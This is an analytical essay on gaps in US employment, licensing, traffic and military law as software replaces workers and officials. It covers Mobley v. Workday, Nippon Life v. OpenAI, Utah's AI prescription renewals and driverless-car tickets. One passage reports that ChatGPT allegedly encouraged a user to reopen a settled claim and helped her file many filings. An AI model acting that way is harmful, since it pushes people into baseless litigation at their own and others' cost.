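When the firm drops to 49 employees, it remains covered by the family-leave law until it no longer meets the 20-week test. But new leave requests fail immediately, because a worker qualifies only if the firm employs at least 50 people, including that worker, within 75 miles.

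The ban on age discrimination stops applying once the firm has fallen to 19 employees and the look-back period has passed. Departing workers also lose the federal right to stay on the firm's health plan at their own expense, though employees are counted differently for this rule. If the firm falls to 14, Title VII and federal disability law also stop applying after a delay.

The firm gives no layoff notice at any point in these years. The WARN Act still applies while the firm shrinks from 120 to 100 employees, but it counts only an "employment loss", which it defines to exclude voluntary departures, retirements and dismissals for cause. Leaving a position unfilled doesn't count either, because it doesn't end anyone's employment.

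The exclusion is sensible for the departing workers, because notice gives people time to look for another job and somebody who resigns has chosen the date. But the employer must also send the notice to the state's service for displaced workers and to the area's chief elected official. Those officials would hear about a factory that closed in one day but not about the 106 jobs that this firm removed. A school-leaver who might have applied for one of those jobs would not hear about the cuts either.

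### Fifty dismissals in one month

If the firm instead still had 120 employees when its software was ready and dismissed 50 of them in June, it would have had to give written notice in April. The WARN Act defines a mass layoff as one in which at least 50 full-time employees, and at least a third of those at the site, lose their jobs within 30 days. The 50 dismissed employees would be 42% of the 120, so both thresholds would be met.

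The Act applies equally to dismissals caused by software. It shortens the notice period for business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen, but a firm that planned the switch to software can hardly claim this exception. If it gave no notice, it owes each dismissed worker up to 60 days' back pay and benefits. It may also owe a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government.

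To limit evasion, the Act counts groups of dismissals together if they fall within 90 days, unless the firm can show that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to avoid the law. If the firm dismisses 30 people in June and 25 in August within that period, the two groups count as one. An employer can still avoid the Act by spacing dismissals further apart. If the firm dismisses 20 people in January, 20 in May and 20 in September, it loses half its staff in a year, but no 90-day period contains more than 20 dismissals.

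The percentage rule also lets employers dismiss more people without notice at larger sites. At a site with 160 full-time employees, 50 dismissals are 31% of the staff, so they would not count as a mass layoff. The employer would have to give notice only if the dismissals came from closing the site or a whole operating unit within it.

### New York's question about automation

New York has its own, stricter notice law. It applies to employers with at least 50 full-time employees (SHRM, *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*). A layoff of 25 full-time workers can trigger the notice requirement if they make up a third of the workers at the site, and employers must usually give 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*).

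In March 2025 New York added a question to the form that employers file for mass layoffs. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and then name the technology. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) described New York as the first state to ask companies whether AI had contributed to a mass layoff.

None of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices by May 2026 had ticked the box to attribute a layoff to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported none on 3 December, but gave no updated number of filings.

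One possible reason is that AI has not caused mass layoffs in New York. The employers gave other causes, including bankruptcy, the end of a contract and relocation. National figures make it hard to believe that AI played no part for any of these employers. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, found that employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21% of the total. However, that figure is not a good measure of AI's effect, because a company that blames AI may look more modern to investors than one that admits its sales are falling.

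Employers also have reasons to leave the box empty. The state changed the form without changing the statute, so employers may doubt that they have to answer, although Gutstein and Uddin call the question mandatory. The National Law Review notes that the state has not made clear what counts as automation, or whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". For example, a company whose software took over some of the work shortly before orders fell can truthfully blame the layoffs on the drop in orders.

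Which employers are asked may matter as much as how honestly they answer. New York asks only those that already have a layoff to report. The invoice firm that shrank from 120 employees to 14 would never have seen the form, so the count of zero is compatible with a good deal of automation.

### Bills on reporting jobs lost to AI

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, the law will require California employers to disclose in their layoff notices when AI or other automated technology is the cause, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change the existing coverage thresholds or the 60-day notice period. Since October, Connecticut has also required layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI. Both states' requirements have a clear legal basis, but a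 firm that shrinks without layoffs still doesn't have to disclose whether AI is the reason.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover such a firm. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI had affected their workforce. Among other things, the reports would have to include positions that a business chose not to refill because of AI, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The legislature passed the bill in 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 4 September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared.

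This bill would require the invoice firm to report the jobs it left unfilled. If its shares were not publicly traded, the requirement would end once it had 50 or fewer employees.

A second New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require notice and a 90-day transition period, with continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. It defines a technological displacement as the "elimination of employment positions", or a cut in hours equal to at least 25% of total workforce time, within 12 months. Automation must be the whole cause or a substantial part of it. Abolishing a post after somebody retires might qualify, since the definition doesn't require a dismissal. But if the 25% minimum applies to positions as well as hours, the invoice firm could stay just below it every year.

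In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Under the Senate bill, they would also report jobs left unfilled because of AI.

All these laws and bills rely on the employer to decide why a job disappeared, which is difficult even for an honest employer. When a clerk retires and nobody replaces her, the reason may be a combination of new software, a lost customer and a reorganisation. Questions about unfilled posts will cover more of automation's effect on jobs than New York's tick box does, but the answers will be even less certain.

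### When employers must bargain over automation

Workers with a union may get a say before their employer introduces the software. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires most private employers to bargain with their employees' union over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The employer must negotiate in good faith before it acts, but it does not have to agree to anything.

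The Supreme Court has never settled whether an employer must bargain over a decision to automate. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), it held that a company should have bargained before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who would do the same work in the same plant. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result, but wrote that investing in labour-saving machinery lay at "the core of entrepreneurial control" and required no bargaining. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, but must bargain over the effects on workers. It expressly left open whether decisions to automate require bargaining.

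A union at the invoice firm could therefore insist on discussing severance pay, retraining and who gets the remaining jobs, and the firm would have to hold these talks early enough for them to matter. Whether the union could also demand bargaining over the purchase itself is uncertain. The firm would compare its software to Stewart's machinery. The union's best reply is that an AI agent, unlike a conveyor belt, resembles the contractor in *Fibreboard*, because the firm pays an outside company to process the same invoices more cheaply and changes little else about the business.

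A union contract can settle in advance whether an employer may automate. The contract that dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified in 2025 bars fully automated terminals, while many others leave decisions about technology to management. A separate law covers federal agencies and lets them choose whether to bargain over the technology they use.

A shrinking payroll affects an employer's duty to bargain with a union less than it affects most employment laws. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, generally decides which private firms to cover by how much business they do, so a firm with 14 employees and high sales remains covered. But the duty exists only where workers have a union, and the Board does not require an employer to bargain with a union over a group that has permanently shrunk to one person.

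### Mobley v. Workday

Firms can also use software to choose whom they hire. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs, starting in 2017, at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday, which replied that discrimination law did not apply to a software vendor.

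A federal judge dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Mobley then amended the complaint to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed that theory to proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, so Workday could be liable if its customers had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting candidates.

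Judge Lin found nothing in the statutes that "distinguishes between delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that unless the vendor could be liable as the employer's agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

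The order is good evidence that courts can apply a law's existing wording to new software, because Congress wrote "agent" into the definition long before such software existed. The court decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against him or anyone else.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Lin again refused to dismiss discrimination claims in June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The plaintiffs then sought to represent much larger groups of applicants.

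Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison could weaken the case considerably, but it relies on applicants' accounts, not measured rejection rates.

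Workday also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If that argument succeeds, recruiters' involvement could make a group claim impossible, much as it can take a hiring tool outside New York City's Local Law 144. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Workers and applicants at very small firms

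Some of the lapses in legal coverage at the invoice firm harm nobody. By the time the firm has 49 employees, software has replaced 71 of its jobs, and family leave has no purpose for a job that no person holds.

The 49 people who remain lose a legal protection. Congress set the minimum at 50 because a small employer may struggle to cover for an absent worker, but a firm that has doubled its output should be able to afford a temporary replacement. The remaining staff may be harder to replace if each of them supervises software that nobody else understands. That depends on how the firm has organised the work, and headcount is a poor guide to it.

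Job applicants have a stronger complaint. Suppose the firm, now with 14 employees, advertises one job and receives 900 applications, and its software rejects 890 of them. A 58-year-old whom the program marks down for age suffers the same wrong as if the firm still had 120 employees. One reason to exempt tiny firms is that each offers few jobs and so does little damage to anyone's prospects, provided that each chooses in its own way. But if thousands of them rent the same program, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere.

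The reasoning in Mobley's case would not close this gap. The definition of an employer that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out covers a person with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age claims, and "any agent" of such a person. A vendor that screens applicants for a 14-person firm is therefore not the agent of a covered employer, even if the vendor itself has thousands of employees.

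California's discrimination law may be broader. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable if the agent has at least five employees. The court did not have to decide whether the client must also have five employees. Workday has argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply in Mobley's case, a claim the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

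Other protection depends on where the applicant lives and on the kind of discrimination. New York State's human rights law covers employers of every size. Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1866 has no minimum headcount, but it covers race and requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when a program has learned a pattern that nobody asked for. No equivalent federal law covers age, so the 58-year-old would have to rely on state law.

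## Licences and the work of unlicensed machines

A doctor with no employees still needs a licence, because licensing laws depend on the kind of work, not the size of the business. Governments license medicine, law and driving because bad work can do serious harm before anyone recognises it as bad. To get a licence, a person must pass an entry test, in some professions after years of training. Licensed professionals also owe clients a duty of care, so clients can sue if the work falls below the standard of a competent colleague. A board can investigate complaints, fine or suspend the professional, and in the worst cases take away the licence the person needs to earn a living.

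### What counts as practising

Licensing statutes usually describe the work and forbid anyone to do it without a licence. California's medical statute, for example, forbids "any person" to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a valid certificate. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note from the law firm Quarles, points out that most state medical and pharmacy laws assume that a human will hold the licence.

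One reading is that software falls outside these laws. A program is not a person, so it cannot practise without a licence any more than a medical textbook can. The patient who follows its advice is treating herself, which is legal. In 2015 a federal appeals court gave this reading some support. David Lola, a lawyer who was paid by the hour to review documents, wanted overtime pay, which lawyers who are practising law cannot claim. The court reasoned that someone who does only work that a machine could do entirely is not practising law. Taken literally, this would shrink the practice of law each time software improved, and little of a lawyer's desk work would now count. But the judges probably did not mean to go that far, since they were considering routine document review in a dispute about pay.

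On the other reading, the company offering the software is practising without a licence. Statutes often define "person" to include companies, so a company can count as diagnosing a patient through its program, as it could through an unlicensed employee. Companies usually can't get a licence. California's medical statute, for example, gives corporations "no professional rights, privileges, or powers".

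When software does work that requires a licence, the law can be read to mean either that no licensing rules apply to the service or that the service is illegal however well it works. A Texas court took the second view in 1999, when it banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts. Within months, the legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

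### The suit over ChatGPT's legal help

A federal court in Chicago may soon have to decide whether OpenAI practised law without a licence. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) makes that accusation in a complaint filed in March, which also alleges interference with a contract and abuse of process. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen it because she had signed a release. According to the complaint, she turned to ChatGPT, which encouraged her to challenge the settlement. She then used it to file 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, and later to bring a new lawsuit. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

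OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. According to the Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), it argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. The first point does little to help OpenAI, because the ban applies to non-lawyers. The second is debatable. Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself, and nobody needs a licence to publish a book of legal forms. But Nippon can answer that a book does not read a particular woman's settlement and write a motion to overturn it. Courts have often treated applying the law to one person's facts as practising law.

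Nippon's choice of statute may have made its case harder. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, explains that Illinois has two relevant laws. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law, and a 1917 act bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Nippon relied on the Attorney Act, although the 1917 act fits OpenAI better. The Attorney Act may still apply, because Illinois's general rules of interpretation allow "person" to include a corporation. The case was pending in October.

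Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon's case against OpenAI is a product liability case, because OpenAI designed a system with nothing to stop it from moving beyond legal information into legal practice. A product liability claim would avoid the question of who was practising, but it would create another problem for Nippon, because Illinois courts generally don't allow such claims for purely financial losses.

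### Therapy chatbots in Illinois and California

Illinois legislated on AI therapy without waiting for the courts to decide. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars any "individual, corporation, or entity" from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed individual conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions, make its own therapeutic decisions or produce a treatment plan that they have not reviewed and approved.

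The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, so it still covers a service when software replaces the therapist. A chatbot does not qualify under the exceptions for peer support and religious counselling, because peer support must come from individuals who have lived through mental illness or addiction, and religious counselling from clergy or other religious leaders.

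A third exception is easier to use, because it covers public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that one app, Ash, was turning away users in Illinois. Another, Earkick, had stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care", according to the same report. A user in distress might have much the same conversation under either name. The Act would not make that conversation confidential, because its confidentiality rule covers only conversations with a licensed professional.

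The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed human is giving the care or advice. It does not otherwise regulate the conversation. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology, one of the licensing boards that enforce the law, says it applies to any person, business or organisation.

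A company that calls its chatbot "Dr Anna, clinical psychologist" would break California law, but it could offer the same chatbot as software that gives advice about anxiety. The law prevents a real deception and does little to restrict useful products, but it doesn't protect a user who knows that Anna is a program and follows its bad advice.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has suspended some licensing rules as an experiment. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process renewals of existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state doesn't enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

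According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's own doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after it has gone. For later requests, the system calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who described Utah's use of AI to renew prescriptions as "giving something that is not human a medical license". The Utah Office of AI Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its agreements don't license AI companies to practise, and that every prescription is issued under the name and licence of a human physician. But the physician can approve a renewal "through the protocol that physicians set", without seeing it. Once the system works alone, the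 physician's name will serve as a deeming provision, and the patient will have somebody to complain about even though no physician asked whether she still needs the drug.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the company's results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic's more widely quoted figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor thought so. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. In 31% of the cases that the system declined to renew and referred to a doctor, the doctors thought it was being too cautious.

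Later figures are less favourable. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September, according to data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic cites. Doctors flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news. On 20 April it called for the trial to be suspended, and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supported that call. The state kept the trial going and set up a joint working group with the board. In October it approved three more trials, which could eventually lead to care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One company,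 Nolla Health, may now use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams.

It is still unclear who would be responsible for a harmful renewal. The Office of AI Policy says that patients keep all their legal remedies and that companies may not broadly disclaim liability. Yet researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The Office may not regard a cap as a broad disclaimer, but a cap could still limit what a patient recovers. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company has a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

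A draft law that the Office published on 24 November would answer Mello's question. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that if a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue whoever controls the system as they would a health care provider. This includes the developer and anyone able to configure the system or switch it off, and a patient could recover the full amount from any of them. Checking a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Such systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, which could not waive malpractice liability. The company would therefore be liable as a doctor is, without needing a medical licence, and the state could stop the service by ending the agreement.

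### A traffic stop with nobody to ticket

Driving is the most common licensed activity, and some cars in California already operate without a licensed driver. One night in late September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a car made an illegal U-turn at a traffic light in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody at the wheel of what was a Waymo driverless taxi. The police wrote on Facebook that they could not issue a ticket because "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and they reported the problem to the company.

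The U-turn was as illegal as if a person had made it, but the ticketing procedure failed because an officer normally gives a ticket for a moving violation to the driver, who signs a promise to appear in court. In 2012, California had defined the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A lawyer could have argued that Waymo was the operator, but police at the roadside had no form for ticketing the company.

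Parking tickets can be issued without a human driver because they go to the vehicle's registered owner. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, with fines totalling about $65,000. A 2017 Texas law also lets police ticket moving violations when there is no human driver, by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic enforcement.

California took a different approach in Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026. If a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, an officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, a term that covers companies such as Waymo. The notice then goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that driverless cars need.

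| | Ticket for a human driver | Notice for a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The driver | The company |
| Direct cost | A fine, usually a few hundred dollars with fees | None |
| Effect on the licence | One point for an illegal U-turn | None unless the DMV acts |
| Who decides what happens next | A traffic court, and the DMV if points build up | The DMV |
| Worst outcome | One person may not drive | The company's whole fleet may not drive |

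Waymo is punished less for a single U-turn than a person would be. A fine would hardly change that, because a few hundred dollars means little to a company its size. The permit matters much more, because the DMV can suspend it, a power no traffic court has. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise never reopened its driverless taxi service.

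The DMV can also impose lesser restrictions, such as limiting the number of cars, but the law sets no number of notices at which the DMV must act. The rule for human drivers would not work for a fleet because it ignores mileage. California treats a driver with four points in a year as negligent and can suspend the licence. That driver might cover 12,000 miles in the year, while a fleet of 1,000 taxis might cover 50 million and, if it drove exactly as badly, would collect about 16,700 points. A sensible limit would have to be a rate per mile and include violations that no officer saw, which can be found only in the company's own records.

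The notice may do more than a ticket to prevent the next offence. A fined driver may learn to avoid illegal U-turns, but Waymo can respond to a notice by correcting the software in every car. Shared software also makes an undetected fault more serious, since the fault may be in every car.

### Registering the designers of trading algorithms

A regulator can license the people who design the software instead of holding the company responsible. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms under federal supervision, did this for share trading. Traders already had to pass an exam and register. As programs took over their work, programmers increasingly decided how a firm traded, without having to do either.

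The Securities and Exchange Commission approved FINRA's new rule in 2016, and it took effect in January 2017. Under the rule, people at member firms must register as securities traders if they are "primarily responsible for the design, development or significant modification" of a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work day to day. A lead developer must register, but a junior programmer who writes part of the code need not. FINRA can now fine or suspend these registered designers and supervisors, or bar them from the industry.

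The exam mainly tests knowledge of trading rules. A programmer can learn from it that sending orders to trade with oneself is illegal, but passing it does not show that the programmer's code is sound. Some disasters also have causes other than the design. Registering the designer would not have prevented the 2012 failure at the brokerage Knight Capital, which lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes after a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers.

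The rule works best where a few identifiable people choose what a program will do. Doctronic fits fairly well, because its physicians write the protocol for renewals and a board could hold them responsible for it. ChatGPT fits much less well, because large teams train such a model for general use, and nobody at OpenAI decided how it should respond to Dela Torre's settlement. FINRA's rule also covers only people who work for its member firms, which would leave out an independent software company selling to a hospital or a law office.

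### Cheap services and individual discipline

Defenders of the new services have a strong argument about access, because the alternative to a chatbot is often no help at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The Utah Office of AI Policy says that rules that predate AI sometimes keep out useful products for reasons unrelated to the danger those rules address. *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Omaar, 2026) argues that avoiding AI does not make it safe.

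Professions also use licensing to protect their income. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the board from competition law. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, would guard against such "turf wars" by requiring a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do in medicine. That seems a poor remedy, because the same supermajority would be needed to restrict a system that had turned out to be dangerous.

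The benefits are also still mostly predicted. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that difficulty in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most of the relevant measurements were due later. Alan Smith, the doctor who chairs the medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. An automatic renewal that saves a patient the trip might miss such changes.

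Dela Torre's case doesn't fit the argument about access very well, because she already had a lawyer and, on Nippon's account, his advice was correct. The insurer and the court bore much of the burden of her filings, which suggests that licensing protects more than the client. A lawyer who filed 21 baseless motions would risk suspension. But Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, many of whom probably had no lawyer to consult. A ban would take AI help away from all of them.

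When there is no individual to discipline, the public's loss depends partly on how well boards discipline people now. Boards take serious action against roughly one US doctor in 1,000 each year, according to Public Citizen. They also rely heavily on complaints, so an agency that can inspect the record of every automated renewal could find errors that no board would hear about. However, the possibility of losing a licence affects even doctors who never face a complaint, and unlike damages, it can't become a business expense.

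A permit for the whole service can replace some of that pressure, as Cruise's suspension showed. Some experts would go further and license the software. Bressman wants AI prescribers to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, and a 2025 bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration cleared it. Doctronic and Waymo already need a state's permission to operate. A general chatbot usually needs no such permission, so no official can suspend it for badly advising someone at home to stop a medicine or reopen a lawsuit.

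## Officials and soldiers who can refuse or report

A leader who plans something illegal has to find people willing to do it. Officials and soldiers can refuse, resign, leak documents or testify to the legislature, and they may hold back because they fear prosecution. This check exists even though hardly any statute makes such acts a trigger for oversight, and no law makes a government drop a plan once enough of its staff object.

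Suppose the mayor of the town with the clearance rule wants to evict a newspaper editor on a pretext. An officer has to order the home cleared, and that officer may refuse or warn the council. Once the program issues the orders, the mayor needs only one employee who can raise the building's score, and can pick someone who won't object.

### What the law assumes about the person

US troops must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly illegal ones. Just Security's *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (2026) quotes the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. A naval handbook also requires violations to be reported promptly. A soldier can argue in defence that they were following orders, but not if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. A military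 appeals court applied a version of this test in 1973, when it upheld Lieutenant William Calley's conviction for murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The test assumes that whoever receives the order has ordinary human judgment and can be blamed for not using it.

Whistleblower laws are written for people who could lose their jobs for reporting wrongdoing. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bars federal agencies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking or abuse of authority. Federal law also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and a separate statute protects service members who go to Congress or an inspector general. These protections are limited. They don't cover leaking classified documents to the press, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation.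 Software doesn't need protection from dismissal, and it won't report anything unless somebody has designed it to.

Personal criminal liability can only deter someone who is able to fear prison. Officials who wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights commit a federal crime, and a soldier who kills outside lawful combat can be charged with murder.

### The legal opinion on the boat strikes

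*Trump Blew Past Legal Concerns Over Boat Strikes* (Goddard, 2025) quotes a Washington Post report that White House aides pushed for lethal strikes on alleged drug boats almost as soon as they took office in January 2025. The aides "repeatedly steamrolled or sidestepped" government lawyers who questioned whether the policy was legal. In July the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel drafted a classified opinion on the subject. The administration's decision to seek the opinion reflected "heightened concerns" among senior civilian and military lawyers, according to the Post article quoted in Techdirt's *DOJ Memo Says It Won't Prosecute US Troops*. The first strike took place on 2 September.

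The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* describes the nearly 50-page opinion. The opinion's theory is that the drugs are lawful military targets because their sale pays for the cartels' supposed armed conflict with the United States, so the deaths of the people on board count as collateral damage. The opinion also concludes that personnel who take part in the strikes are immune from prosecution.

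Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains why opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel have almost the same effect as a pardon, even though the office cannot grant immunity the way a president can. Punishing someone who reasonably relied on official advice that an act was legal would violate due process. Prosecutors also hesitate to disregard an earlier administration's opinions, because officials would then stop trusting the current administration's. Eric Holder, President Obama's attorney general, had called the CIA's interrogation programme under President Bush unlawful, but he refused to prosecute anyone who had followed the office's guidance in good faith.

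Others are less sure that the opinion would hold up as a defence. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept that relying on it in good faith would be "a significant hurdle to prosecution" but not immunity. Experts quoted in The Independent's *‘Just following orders’?* thought that a later administration or a federal judge might reject the defence. Even so, an officer deciding whether to refuse an order as illegal could now cite a 50-page opinion that it was legal.

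The Star's *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops* (2025) notes that such opinions are neither rare nor surprising, so this one does not prove that anyone was about to refuse. But administrations routinely ask for them because officials want protection before they act, which is evidence that people take the risk of prosecution seriously.

Suppose instead that an autonomous system had picked the boats and fired on them under a standing instruction from the president. The administration would probably still have wanted a legal opinion, since the actual opinion also covers the president's constitutional powers and argues that the War Powers Resolution does not apply. The defense secretary and whoever set up the system would have wanted legal protection too. But Just Security estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people could be liable for the actual strikes, from the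 admiral in command to the drone operator. A president who needed only a dozen people could choose ones who would not ask for legal reassurance.

### What the objections achieved

The lawyers' objections did not stop the campaign. By 30 November 2026 the military had disclosed 73 strikes, which had killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The objections may explain part of the delay between January and September 2025, though the government also needed time to move ships into the region.

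Objecting may have hurt officers' careers. Several officials suggested to The Intercept that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired Rear Admiral Milton Sands, the head of Naval Special Warfare Command, because of the admiral's concerns about the planned attacks. The Pentagon denied this. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, announced in October 2025 that he would retire years early.

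Consulting a lawyer did not prevent the most disputed attack either. On 2 September 2025, the U.S. military struck a boat, then killed the survivors in a second strike. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reported that Admiral Frank Bradley sought a senior military lawyer's advice before ordering the second strike. The administration defended it as lawful, although the order closely resembles the Law of War Manual's example of one that troops must refuse.

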